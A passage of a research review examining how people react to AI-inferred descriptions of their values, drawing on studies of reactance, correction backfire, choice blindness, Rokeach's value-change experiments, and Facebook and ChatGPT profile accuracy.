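The experiments had no group that chose without advice, so they can't directly show backfire, where advice makes people less likely to do what it recommends than if they had received none. The closest substitute is the students in the first experiment who read advice from a stranger at a shopping mall. About 60% of them chose bar C, whether the stranger was for it or against it. When the magazine advised against bar C, 92.9% chose it, which suggests backfire, but each group had only about sixteen students.

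### When an algorithm predicts the choice

The magazine urged students to do something, while a prediction only states what someone will do. *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) describes an early test of whether people defy predictions too. In 1975, Hannah and colleagues gave people a personality test and had them choose between pairs of card designs. The researchers then claimed to have used the test to predict people's next choices with low, medium or high accuracy. People who believed the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who believed it was low.

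This result is awkward for value models because it suggests that people may resist a system more when they think it knows them well. However, the participants had nothing to lose by preferring one card design to another.

Gorny and colleagues gave 754 people from the US and UK 200 points each, worth £2, and asked how much they would send to a stranger. An algorithm trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used details such as age, income and religion to predict whether each person would send up to 50 points, 51 to 100, or more than 100. Some participants read their prediction before they decided.

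Reading a prediction did not significantly affect whether people's choices fell outside the predicted range, except among highly reactant people, who departed from it by sending less. Giving fell most among people who learned that a human expert had tested the tool and decided not to show them its prediction. If that result holds up, a company that builds a value model and hides it from users could also provoke a reaction.

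Some departures from a prediction reflect the algorithm's errors rather than defiance. The algorithm mispredicted 38% of earlier decisions, made by people who had never seen a prediction. Always predicting the middle range would have been more accurate, since about 70% of those decisions fell there. To find out how many people defy an algorithm, researchers have to subtract the departures that would have happened anyway.

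*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) found that people adjusted their choices towards an AI's predictions. The experiments used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always earned a dollar more than taking only Box B. Even so, 41% of people took only Box B in the first experiment, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. In the second experiment, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random device.

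These people acted as if the AI had correctly predicted their choices, although it had no predictive ability. But they hadn't seen the prediction when they chose, so they had no specific prediction to defy. In a later experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The prediction was always the same. People's choices differed from it 49% of the time in the first round and 41% in the last.

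Only the people for whom the AI always predicted "both boxes" changed their behaviour. Box B was always empty for them, so they may just have learned to take the sure dollar. That would explain much of the change more simply than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado describe. Neither this experiment nor Gorny and colleagues' provides evidence that most people set out to prove an algorithm wrong.

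### Three reasons to refuse an accurate description

Ines could refuse an accurate summary because it feels like pressure, because she dislikes a machine scoring her, or because she distrusts what the company will do with it. Only the first is reactance in Brehm's sense, though distrust can contribute to it. Her click alone wouldn't show which of these reasons applied.

Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, asked 446 people in the UK whether it would be acceptable for AI to measure various traits from people's digital behaviour. For moral traits such as loyalty and generosity, 40% of answers were on the "unacceptable" side and 26% on the "acceptable" side. For traits such as leadership and orderliness, the figures were 35% and 29%, so the objection was only partly about morals. People found scoring more acceptable when they expected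 AI to do it well.

Purcell and Bonnefon think people expect poor results partly because they consider themselves unusual. In their next experiment, 495 Americans answered questions about care, fairness, loyalty and authority, and received one of sixteen moral profiles. They then saw an unlabeled chart of how common each profile was and guessed which bar was theirs. Eighty-eight percent chose a bar lower than their own. The bias remained when another 496 people were offered a bonus for correct guesses.

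Arithmetic explains some of that 88%. Most people have one of the more common profiles, which leaves more room to guess too low than too high, and someone with the most common profile can't guess too high. But blind guessing would probably produce a lower figure. In a final experiment with 506 people, those who thought AI would struggle more with unusual profiles also tended to think it would do worse with their own.

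Ines could therefore reject her summary before reading it, believing that no machine could understand someone like her. Her answer would then be the same whether or not the summary was correct. Purcell and Bonnefon didn't ask about human scorers, so we can't tell how much of the resistance is to machines and how much to being scored at all.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, asked 192 Hungarian employees to imagine receiving a performance review from a supervisor. Everyone read the same text, which praised their punctuality and asked them to communicate better, but the supposed author varied. The employees rated their reactions from 1 to 7, where higher is more favourable.

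| Supposed author | How it would make them feel | Willingness to correct the mistake | Effect on the relationship with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.76 | 6.02 | 4.69 |
| Supervisor, with AI refining the text | 4.48 | 5.56 | 4.22 |
| AI, with the supervisor's approval | 4.43 | 5.18 | 3.98 |
| AI alone | 3.86 | 4.43 | 3.23 |

Feedback from AI alone differed significantly from supervisor feedback on all three measures, but feedback from a supervisor with AI help did not. Employees who were more anxious about AI didn't react noticeably worse to its feedback, although they expected to dwell more on feedback from any source.

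These results may reflect disappointment with the supervisor more than dislike of AI. Marót and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote, "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI". A supervisor who leaves feedback to AI has skipped part of their job, whereas Ines's assistant isn't replacing anyone. The employees also never rated the feedback's accuracy, so they might have accepted the AI's criticism as true and still resented it, just as Swann's students disliked some notes they thought were true.

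In other settings, people don't prefer a human source. Logg, Minson and Moore found that people making forecasts and visual estimates followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants in a study by Lee and colleagues considered AI predictions of how they would invest roughly as valid as predictions from personality psychology. So a general dislike of machines probably doesn't explain most rejections, though it may matter more when the subject is morals or relationships.

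If people distrust the scorer's purpose, they may reject even a description they privately think is right. Ines might click "wrong" hoping the company will delete her profile. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1962 experiment in which smokers agreed more with a message playing down the link between smoking and lung cancer when they believed the speaker didn't know they were listening. The message was the same, but a speaker who doesn't know people are listening can't be trying to manipulate them.

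Most of Yun and colleagues' participants accepted their graph despite worrying about companies, but they were talking to researchers, so admitting it was accurate didn't give a company anything. A product could ask "Is this accurate?" and "May we use this?" separately, and honour a "no" to the second whatever the answer to the first. Otherwise, users who want their profile deleted have a good reason to call it wrong.

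To find out which of the three reasons matters most, researchers could keep a description's content the same and vary one thing at a time: how forceful the wording is, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and what it will be used for.

### How common is backfire?

The best-known evidence for backfire comes from politics. For *When Corrections Fail* (2010), the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. Some versions included a correction, which said that an official US report had found no stockpiles. About two thirds of the conservatives who read the correction believed the weapons had existed, compared with about a third of those who didn't read it.

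A second experiment found a similar result among conservatives for a claim about tax cuts, but not among liberals for a claim about stem cell research. A slightly reworded correction about weapons no longer backfired among conservatives as a whole. The effect was inconsistent from the start, and the groups of conservatives were small.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Nyhan agreed in a 2021 review that backfire is rare, and argued that false beliefs last mainly because the effect of corrections fades and people keep hearing the original claims.

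In two experiments with 388 and 532 people, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) asked participants to rate 21 false claims twice, with only some of them reading corrections in between. No claim backfired more among people who had read the correction than among those who hadn't. The claims that seemed to backfire most were ones people rated inconsistently from one time to the next. This is probably why corrections sometimes seem to backfire, because when answers are that noisy, some people will always appear to believe a false claim more the second time.

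### From facts about Iraq to facts about oneself

This last finding applies to value models. In Yun and colleagues' study, participants' answers to the three items on independent thinking were barely consistent with each other. If people saw a description of how independent they were and then answered those items again, many of their answers would move away from the description by chance. Researchers would need a comparison group that answered twice without seeing any description. Only movement beyond that group's would count as backfire.

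Wood and Porter's reassuring result is harder to apply to predictions about people. Ines can make a prediction about her false by going to her sister's dinner, whereas a reader who resents a correction about weapons in Iraq can't change whether the weapons existed. A correction also leaves readers free to do as they like, so it gives them less reason for reactance than an assistant that tells them what they want. People might therefore defy descriptions of themselves more often than factual corrections. The experiments with predictions are better evidence on this, and they found defiance mainly among reactant people.

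Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found that Donald Trump's supporters accepted corrections of his false claims but liked him no less afterwards. Ines could similarly accept every fact behind her summary, including the four drafts of her post, without changing her mind about whether recognition matters more to her than family, and her agreement on those facts wouldn't establish that it does.

### Worthless or only noisier?

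How much damage reactance does to a rejection depends on whether it affects correct and incorrect descriptions equally. Suppose that without reactance people would accept 80% of correct descriptions and 40% of incorrect ones, and that each description has a 50% chance of being correct. These numbers are invented:

| Who refuses | Hit rate (h) | False-acceptance rate (f) | Chance of being correct after a yes | After a no |
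|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% | 25% |
| A quarter of users refuse every description | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% | 36% |
| Half of users refuse every description | 0.40 | 0.20 | 67% | 43% |
| A quarter refuse only correct descriptions | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Half refuse only correct descriptions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% |

Some users reject every description, for example because they object on principle to a machine scoring their morals. They lower h and f by the same proportion, which makes a "no" less informative but leaves a "yes" exactly as informative as before. A "no" becomes worthless only if people reject correct descriptions much more often than incorrect ones, as in the last row.

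Hannah and colleagues' experiment is the main reason to worry that accurate descriptions provoke more pushback, since people defied the predictor more when they thought it was accurate. But they were responding to the test's reputation, and a system with a good reputation can still be wrong about a particular person. A false description can also arouse reactance, perhaps more, since it pushes people towards something they don't want.

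None of these experiments measured the effect on h and f, which would require showing people both correct and incorrect descriptions of their values, each in forceful and mild wording. The existing evidence suggests that reactance usually makes rejection a less reliable sign that a description is wrong, but not an uninformative one. Forceful language has a small average effect, and predictions didn't significantly change how often people stayed within the predicted range. For highly reactant people under pressure, a "no" could be almost uninformative. In Fitzsimons and Lehmann's car experiment, highly reactant people were nearly twice as likely to choose the best car when advised against it as when advised to choose it.

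### Wordings and settings that reduce reactance

The simplest change is to replace commands with suggestions. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the forceful messages in Ma and colleagues' review used expressions such as "must" and "have to", while the milder ones used words like "could" and "consider". The number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted, so removing every "must" may not be enough if the message as a whole still sounds like an order. Ines would find it easier to disagree with "You often talk about recognition at work. Does that matter more to you than family?" than with "You want recognition."

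Reminding people that they can refuse also helps. Rosenberg and colleagues recommend ending a forceful message with a line such as "The choice is yours", but warn that this can fail or even do harm if the message was already mild. Offering a choice also reduced reactance in a study of cancer-prevention advice, where people could pick sunscreen or protective clothing. An assistant could similarly show Ines two or three possible rankings of her values and let her pick one or write her own.

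*The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* reports that people found unsolicited advice less useful than advice they had asked for, and were less likely to follow it. The evidence was a survey of remembered conversations and a hypothetical scenario. A summary that Ines requests should therefore meet less resistance than one that appears unrequested, although the users who request summaries may also be the most willing to believe them.

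Reactant people, who tend to resist being told what to do, seem to benefit most from a gentler approach. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients and found that highly reactant patients did better in less directive therapy, a large effect of 0.79 standard deviations. The studies measured how well treatment worked, so they don't show that these patients judged descriptions of themselves more accurately.

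Some ways of reducing reactance would make people's answers less reliable as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues report that people who felt uncertain reacted no more strongly to a controlling message than to a supportive one. They also describe experiments in which giving people a first message to resist made a second message more persuasive. A company could use either method to get more users to accept their value profiles, but users may then accept false profiles more readily too. Before adopting a gentler wording because it raises approval, a company should test whether it also raises approval of decoy profiles.

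## When the description changes the person

Some people come to resemble the description they are shown. Ines's later answers might then match her summary only because she read it. Psychologists have produced such changes with secretly altered surveys, rankings of values and targeted advertisements. They have found it harder to establish which changes last, and whether people's values changed or only their answers.

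### Arguing for a view they hadn't given

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve moral statements on a clipboard, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email.

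The researchers had lightly glued a slip of paper over part of the first page on the clipboard, hiding a second set of statements with the opposite meaning. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue there and stayed behind. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings appeared next to the reversed statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

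The experimenter asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each position as a question beginning "so you do agree that". People still accepted more than half of the reversed answers, and 69% accepted at least one. Those who objected usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness".

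Many people also defended the switched answers. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. For 53% of the participants, all three raters agreed that the person had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

People noticed a reversal more often when their original rating was extreme, but even at the ends of the scale they missed nearly a third of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

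Some participants might have noticed and been too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy. Afterwards, they asked increasingly pointed questions and counted anyone who claimed to have been suspicious as having noticed. People might also have had no real opinion to begin with. Hall and colleagues reply that this would mean about half of Swedes have no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day.

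The principle about welfare and integrity ranks one good above another, as Ines's summary does, and people missed reversed principles about as often as reversed issues. But they had a better reason to trust the clipboard than Ines has to trust an inference, because the ratings were in their own handwriting. The closest equivalent for Ines would be an assistant that wrongly tells her, "You said in March that your career comes first."

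If people accept half of such false records and an assumed 95% of true ones, acceptance raises the chance that a record is true from 50% to only 66%. A rejection lowers it to 9%, because people would rarely dispute something they had said.

### One week later

Hall and colleagues explained the trick to everyone straight away, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues waited a week before explaining it.

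In the first experiment, 140 people marked how far they agreed with twelve political statements on a line from 0 to 100. One statement was that Swedish schools should return to state control. A tablet app then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only read out where they stood, while the other half also explained why. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people.

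People accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side of the line from their original answer:

| What happened to the answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App altered it, person accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
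| App altered it, person corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| App left it alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The figures for accepted answers probably exaggerate the effect. People were more likely to accept a change to an answer they had felt unsure about, and those answers might have drifted anyway. The app chose at random which answers to alter, so it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, accepted or not, with the unaltered ones. The effect is smaller by this measure but still present. After a week, about 26% of the altered answers in the first experiment were on the opposite side, compared with 12% of the unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 27% and 17%.

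A company could easily mistake this effect for accuracy. Suppose its value model has the wrong direction for 100 users, and the company checks the model against a questionnaire they fill in a week after seeing their profiles. If they behaved like the people in the first experiment, their answers would match about 26 of the wrong profiles, compared with about 12 if they had never seen them.

Explaining a false answer increased its effect. In the two experiments combined, people who accepted a false answer and only read it aloud moved about 20 points towards it, while those who also gave reasons moved about 30. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who talked for longer didn't move noticeably further.

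If an assistant's summary of Ines is wrong, asking her why it fits could help convince her that it's right, even though the question would look like a way of checking the summary. In Yun and colleagues' study, a participant called P6 gave in to reasons that an AI had written for him, and people may find reasons they think up themselves at least as persuasive.

People who corrected an altered answer hardly changed their views. This fits Swann and Hill's finding that a chance to object helps people keep their view of themselves, although the people who objected here were also already surer of their answers.

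Strandberg and colleagues tested opinions about specific policies, which may be easier to shift than values. The participants may also have remembered the positions they had defended and repeated them to be consistent. A week is also a short time. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues (2014) in which false feedback about which faces people preferred changed their preferences at first, but not a week later.

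### Students who ranked freedom first and equality eleventh

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values by giving them true information. In 1971 he described his method as making people aware of existing inconsistencies among their values and attitudes. His Value Survey asks people to rank eighteen goals, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, by importance.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, describes the main experiment, which Rokeach ran with students at Michigan State University:

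1. Students ranked the eighteen values for themselves, then guessed how the university's students ranked them on average.
2. They saw the real averages for 298 students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's.
3. They compared their own rankings with the averages and said whether they sympathised with the civil rights movement.
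4. They saw a second table, in which opponents of civil rights ranked freedom high and equality very low, while activists put equality above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents were indifferent to other people's freedom.
5. They compared their own rankings with this table too, then said whether they were satisfied with where they had put each value.

A control group only ranked the values. Rokeach tested everyone again after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. Unlike the control group, the students who had gone through the exercise generally ranked both freedom and equality higher than before. At the two later tests, their racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian. As long as 21 months afterwards, they were more likely to do things like join the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

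Unlike the people in the choice blindness experiments, who moved towards a false description of themselves, these students were shown an accurate description and moved away from it. For example, a student might be told, correctly, that she had ranked equality fourteenth, and then raise it to eighth. A value model that was right in October would then be wrong by January, partly because she had been shown her own ranking.

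Rokeach thought people changed their values because they were dissatisfied with themselves. A student who thinks of herself as fair notices that she has ranked equality near the bottom, feels uncomfortable and moves it up. Rokeach would not expect someone who is happy to care little about equality to change, because she has no such conflict. McLellan concludes that an experimenter can move people's values only towards standards they already hold.

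*Long-Term Value Change Initiated by Computer Feedback* (1975) reports an experiment in which Rokeach used the same method but had a computer supply the feedback.

### Which part of the exercise mattered

Seeing one's own ranking mattered least. In an experiment McLellan ran with Rokeach in 1972, students who never ranked their own values changed about as much as those who did. They presumably knew roughly where they would have put equality.

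McLellan then tested the other parts on 300 students, whose values he measured three weeks before the exercise and four weeks after it. One group received the experimenter's interpretation without the other students' rankings. Another group saw those rankings but interpreted them alone. Neither group significantly changed its ranking of freedom or equality.

A chart that shows Ines only her own scores would therefore probably influence her less than one that also included the line "Most users put caring in their top three" and an explanation of what a lower rank suggests about a person. A designer who wants to find out what Ines values should leave out both additions until she has answered. Many designers would add the comparison without hesitation, because people like to see how they compare.

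### Did the values change, or only the answers?

The experimenter in Rokeach's exercise came close to telling students which ranking a decent person would give. Participants often pick up on such hints, which psychologists call demand characteristics, and give the answer the experimenter seems to want.

McLellan argues that his results count against this explanation, since students didn't change just because an experimenter suggested it. His argument is fair for the group that heard the interpretation but didn't see other students' rankings. It is less convincing for the group that had to interpret the rankings alone, because removing the experimenter's comments also removed the clearest hint about which answer was admirable. A 1972 study by Rokeach and Cochrane provides better evidence. It found that students changed no more when they did the exercise face to face than when they did it anonymously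 in a classroom. If they had mainly wanted to look good, we would expect the face-to-face version to have more effect.

A related experiment did produce changes that look like demand effects. Weddell (1971), in *The Functional Relationship Between Values, Attitudes, and Black Militancy*, adapted Rokeach's method for Black students at a university in the American South. As McLellan describes it, Weddell showed them figures in which students committed to helping the Black community ranked "black value system" second and "a world at peace" sixteenth. Students he tested immediately afterward ranked the two values differently from a control group, but those he tested three or six weeks later did not.

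A lasting change in someone's values may not be genuine. In *Evaluation apprehension as a factor in the Rokeach Value Change Paradigm*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, participants read a message designed to make them more or less worried about being judged. Some of the messages also hinted that they should rank "a world of beauty" higher or lower. Worried participants who got the upward hint ranked it higher than unworried participants who got the same hint, and still did so six weeks later. They were also the only group whose behaviour had changed. A wish to make a good impression can apparently last for weeks and affect behaviour as well as questionnaire answers.

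This experiment means that six weeks of stable answers can't rule out that Rokeach's students were only trying to look good. It doesn't show that they were, since his follow-ups ran much longer.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a value change. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin define it as a change in how someone rates or ranks a value on a questionnaire, because they assume people know what their values are. By that definition, the worried participants' values changed. If a change counts only when the person endorses it on reflection, we would need to know whether the participants stood by their new rankings once they had stopped worrying about the researcher.

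### The army officers who changed without feedback

The US Army tried Rokeach's method without success. Pleban, Dyer and colleagues (1983), in *Self-Confrontation as a Means of Changing the Values and Behavior*, surveyed new infantry officers and picked 178 who gave a low rating to one of three values that successful senior officers rated highly: a sense of accomplishment, national security and physical fitness. About half then learned by letter that they had rated the value lower than their peers had, and that senior officers thought highly of it. The others got no letter.

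By the end of the 14-week course, officers rated the value about one point higher on a seven-point scale, whether or not they had received the letter. Ratings of national security, for instance, rose from 3.83 to 5.14 with the letter and from 3.85 to 4.76 without it, and the difference between the groups wasn't significant.

Pleban and colleagues attributed the rise to regression to the mean. They had chosen people for their unusually low ratings, and some of those ratings were low by chance, so the next ones would tend to be higher whatever happened in between. Fourteen weeks of infantry training may also have helped. Without the comparison group, the researchers might have credited the letter with the whole increase.

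A value model that highlights whatever is most unusual about its user creates the same problem. If Ines's assistant tells her she scores unusually low on tradition, her next score will probably be higher, and she may seem to be rebelling against the description or trying to improve.

The letter may have had some effect on behaviour. Among officers who had rated a sense of accomplishment low, those who got the letter received better ratings for leadership in the field and took less time to run two miles. But Pleban and colleagues compared five measures of performance for each of three values, so a couple of differences could easily be due to chance. They suspect that the letter did little because the three values were only weakly related to performance.

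### Labels from advertisements and horoscopes

Rokeach's experimenter told people what their values implied about them. An advertisement can have a similar effect without mentioning its reader. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied ads that people believed a company had chosen for them based on their online activity. If Ines thinks her browsing triggered an ad for a leadership course, she can infer that a system has classified her as ambitious.

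Summers and colleagues found that people changed how they saw themselves to match these implied labels, which made them more interested in the product and affected other behaviour related to the label. The effect appeared only if the label was plausibly connected to what people had done before, so an ad for climbing gear should have little effect on the self-image of someone who has never done anything like climbing.

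This condition makes the result harder to interpret. A plausible label may have persuaded people of something new, or it may have reminded them of something true that they rarely thought about. For value models, it also means the most influential mistakes are likely to be small. Ines would laugh at a summary that called her a thrill-seeker, but she might become more ambitious after reading one that slightly exaggerated her ambition.

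Delaney and Woodyard (1974) reported that after people read an astrological description of themselves, their answers to a personality inventory also moved towards it. The astrologers in Carlson's study had done no better than guessing, so a match that appears only after people have read their descriptions is no evidence for astrology. A researcher who gave out the inventory only afterwards would see the match but couldn't tell that reading the description had caused it.

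### Three histories behind one yes

Suppose Ines reads that recognition matters more to her than family, and says that it fits. She could have got there in three ways.

She may have accepted a mistake in the summary. Family mattered most to her before she read it and still does, but the assistant sounded well informed and she couldn't think of a counterexample. She soon forgets the summary, and the next time family conflicts with another priority, she goes to her sister's dinner.

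An AI's summary of a person's values may be false when she reads it and become true later. Suppose it says that she puts recognition first. She starts to think of herself as ambitious, takes on a project she would once have refused, and enjoys the praise. A year later, she does put recognition first.

A person can make an incorrect description of her values true by believing it and acting on it. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* describes a study in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the researchers followed their behaviour for up to four months. Believing in the illness couldn't make it real. But if a system had wrongly told one of them that she disliked egg salad, and she avoided it from then on because she believed this, the description would have become true.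 Values are like tastes in this respect, so an incorrect value model can produce its own evidence.

The remaining possibility is that the summary was right about how Ines had been living, and that reading it made her want to live differently, as Rokeach hoped would happen. Ines winces but agrees that the summary fits, then begins turning down work dinners. If the company asks her again a year later, she will say that the summary doesn't fit, and she'll be right. The company would then record an error in the model, even though the model was correct when she first read the summary.

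### What to measure, and when

Her yes is the same in all three cases, but her choices before and long after it are not:

| What happened | Before she reads the summary | Soon after | Many months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepted a mistake | Chooses family | Says that recognition comes first | Chooses family |
| A false summary became true | Chooses family | Says that recognition comes first | Chooses recognition |
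| She noticed a conflict | Chooses recognition but wants to put family first | Says that the summary fits and that she dislikes it | Chooses family |

Studies most often lack a measurement taken before the person sees the AI's description. Researchers would need to record how Ines ranks her values, what she chooses when two of them clash, and how she would like to rank them. If they recorded only her ranking, they might find "family" at the top both before and a year later, and conclude that nothing had changed, even though she was living differently. It would help to take each measurement twice before she sees the description, because answers can change without it. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, 12% to 17% of the answers that the app did not alter changed sides within a week, so one changed answer from one person is very weak evidence that the description changed her.

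Whoever shows a person an AI's summary of her values should record soon afterward whether she thinks it fits, and only then ask her why, because explaining can strengthen a false belief. They should also ask whether she endorses it, which is the quickest way to distinguish someone who has noticed a conflict from someone who has simply agreed.

The last measurement should come many months later. The changes in Weddell's experiment had disappeared after three weeks, but those produced by worry about being judged were still there after six. The measurement should also take place somewhere that doesn't remind Ines of the assistant, and should include choices that require her to give something up. Joining the NAACP is a better measure than moving equality up a list, although students who remembered the experiment could still have connected it with the NAACP.

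As in the army study, the researchers also need a comparison group, in this case randomly chosen users who never see their value models. The summaries may have pushed some users towards recognition and others away from it, as the magazine's advice did with granola bars, and this could leave both groups with the same average. The researchers should therefore also compare people who had similar values at the start.

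Researchers could learn more by showing different users opposite summaries. If those told "recognition first" moved towards recognition and those told "family first" moved towards family, the text would be changing them whatever they valued before. If both groups moved towards family, they would more likely be following a standard they already held, as Rokeach's theory predicts, or giving the answer that sounds better. To separate these two explanations, researchers could tell people how the summaries were made, ask them again when nobody seemed to be judging them, and see whether they kept to their new choices.

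But an experiment like this might make a false summary true for some participants. Strandberg and colleagues told their participants about the altered answers after a week. In a year-long study, someone might change jobs because of a false description before the researchers explain that it was false. It would be safer to use false profiles only in short studies, and in long studies to compare people who see their real profile with people who see none.

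## Advertising, music and chatbot-memory profiles shown to their owners

Researchers created most of the profiles in these experiments specifically for the studies. Companies hold far more profiles, and some let users see their own. The best early evidence of what users think of such profiles comes from Facebook, which sorted people into categories for advertisers to choose from and listed each user's categories on a page called "Your ad preferences".

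### Facebook's list of interests

Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 963 American adults with Facebook accounts. In autumn 2018 these people logged in, opened the page and answered questions about what they saw. Eleven percent found no categories, so the shares look different depending on whether we count them:

| Answer | All 963 users | The 850 with a list |
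|---|---|---|
| The list is very or somewhat accurate | 59% | 67% |
| The list is not very or not at all accurate | 27% | 31% |
| Not very or not at all comfortable that Facebook made it | 51% | 58% |
| Didn't know the list existed | 74% | 84% |

Of the people with a list, 15% called it very accurate and 52% chose "somewhat". The second answer is hard to interpret because 38% of these people had at least 21 categories and had to give one verdict on all of them. Forer had found that overall verdicts mislead more than judgements of single statements. Pew also didn't show anyone a stranger's list, so we don't know how many people would have called that "somewhat accurate" too.

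The political labels are a better test because they're specific. Facebook had given one to about half of all users, calling 34% of those people liberal, 29% moderate and 35% conservative. Seventy-three percent of them said the label described their views at least somewhat accurately, and 27% said it didn't. Random labels would have matched only about a third of the time if people described themselves in the same proportions. But the 73% may include near misses, since a mild liberal might accept "moderate" as somewhat accurate. Self-described moderates disagreed with their labels most often (36%), compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals.

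Hitlin and Rainie point out that the label may not matter much to advertisers. Someone who would never call herself a liberal may still share the interests of people who do, and an advertiser mainly wants to know what she'll respond to. Her rejection of the label is good evidence of how she describes herself, but much weaker evidence that the category fails to predict what she'll click on.

### How Facebook came to list an interest

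Aafaq Sabir, Evan Lafontaine and Anupam Das of North Carolina State University studied where Facebook's ad interests came from. For *Analyzing the Impact and Accuracy of Facebook Activity on Facebook's Ad-Interest Inference Process* (2022), they created 14 new accounts and controlled everything the accounts did. Scrolling through a page could be enough for Facebook to infer an interest, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Facebook profiling wide off the mark* (2022). The marketing news site Search Engine Land reports that 33.22% of the inferred interests were inaccurate or irrelevant.

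These accounts had no real owners, so the researchers judged the interests themselves. They knew exactly what each account had done, and they had no self-image to protect. Sabir and colleagues then turned to real users around the world. The figure was similar, at about 30%, as an article for advertisers called *Study Suggests 30-Percent of Facebook Interests Are Inaccurate or Irrelevant* reports. The two groups of interests were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that users who reject an interest are often catching a real mistake. (It is a share of interests, so it shouldn't be confused with Pew's 31%, which is a share of people.)

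Facebook made these mistakes partly because it apparently ignored whether someone had mentioned a thing with pleasure or disgust. In the same article's example, a user posts about disliking green cheese, and Facebook infers an interest in it and may show the user ads for it.

A value model that made this mistake would do more harm. If Ines complained for a week about a colleague who cares only about awards, the model could list awards among her values. Her rejection would in that case be strong evidence that the model was wrong, because she could point to the messages, which anyone could read.

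### Accurate and unwelcome

A person can think a profile is accurate and still object to its existence. In Pew's survey, 48% of the people who called their list accurate were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it, as were 78% of those who called it inaccurate. Out of every 100 people with a list, about 32 found it accurate but were uncomfortable, and 24 found it inaccurate and were uncomfortable, so a company that treated all discomfort as a sign of error would be wrong more often than right.

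One explanation for the gap between 48% and 78% is that being misdescribed is annoying. Another is that people who resent being categorised may be quicker to call the categories wrong, which would be consistent with reactance. Pew asked about accuracy before comfort, but the order of the questions doesn't show which judgement people formed first.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked both questions about individual inferences. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that drew inferences from them. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the writer feels pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about twelve inferences from 1 to 5. The participant selected half of these, and the tool selected the other half because it judged them especially sensitive.

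Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences accurate (a 4 or 5) and about 34 inaccurate (a 1 or 2). They were uncomfortable with 37 inferences, 15 they rated accurate and 22 they rated inaccurate. These included inferences about one participant's gender identity and another's unpublished research.

Participants also thought that 23 of the accurate inferences weren't useful for the system to know. One agreed with the tool's conclusion about how she planned things but couldn't see "why it would want to know that". Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family. If an assistant offers these people only a "remove" button, it will record a correct inference as a mistake.

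Only 9% of the accurate inferences made participants uncomfortable, far below Pew's 48%. The studies asked different questions, and people who volunteer their chat histories are probably relaxed about privacy. Who uses the profile also seems to matter, and Facebook had made its list for advertisers. Participants' comfort averaged 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company would use an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it, and 2.34 when outside apps would use it to act on the person's behalf.

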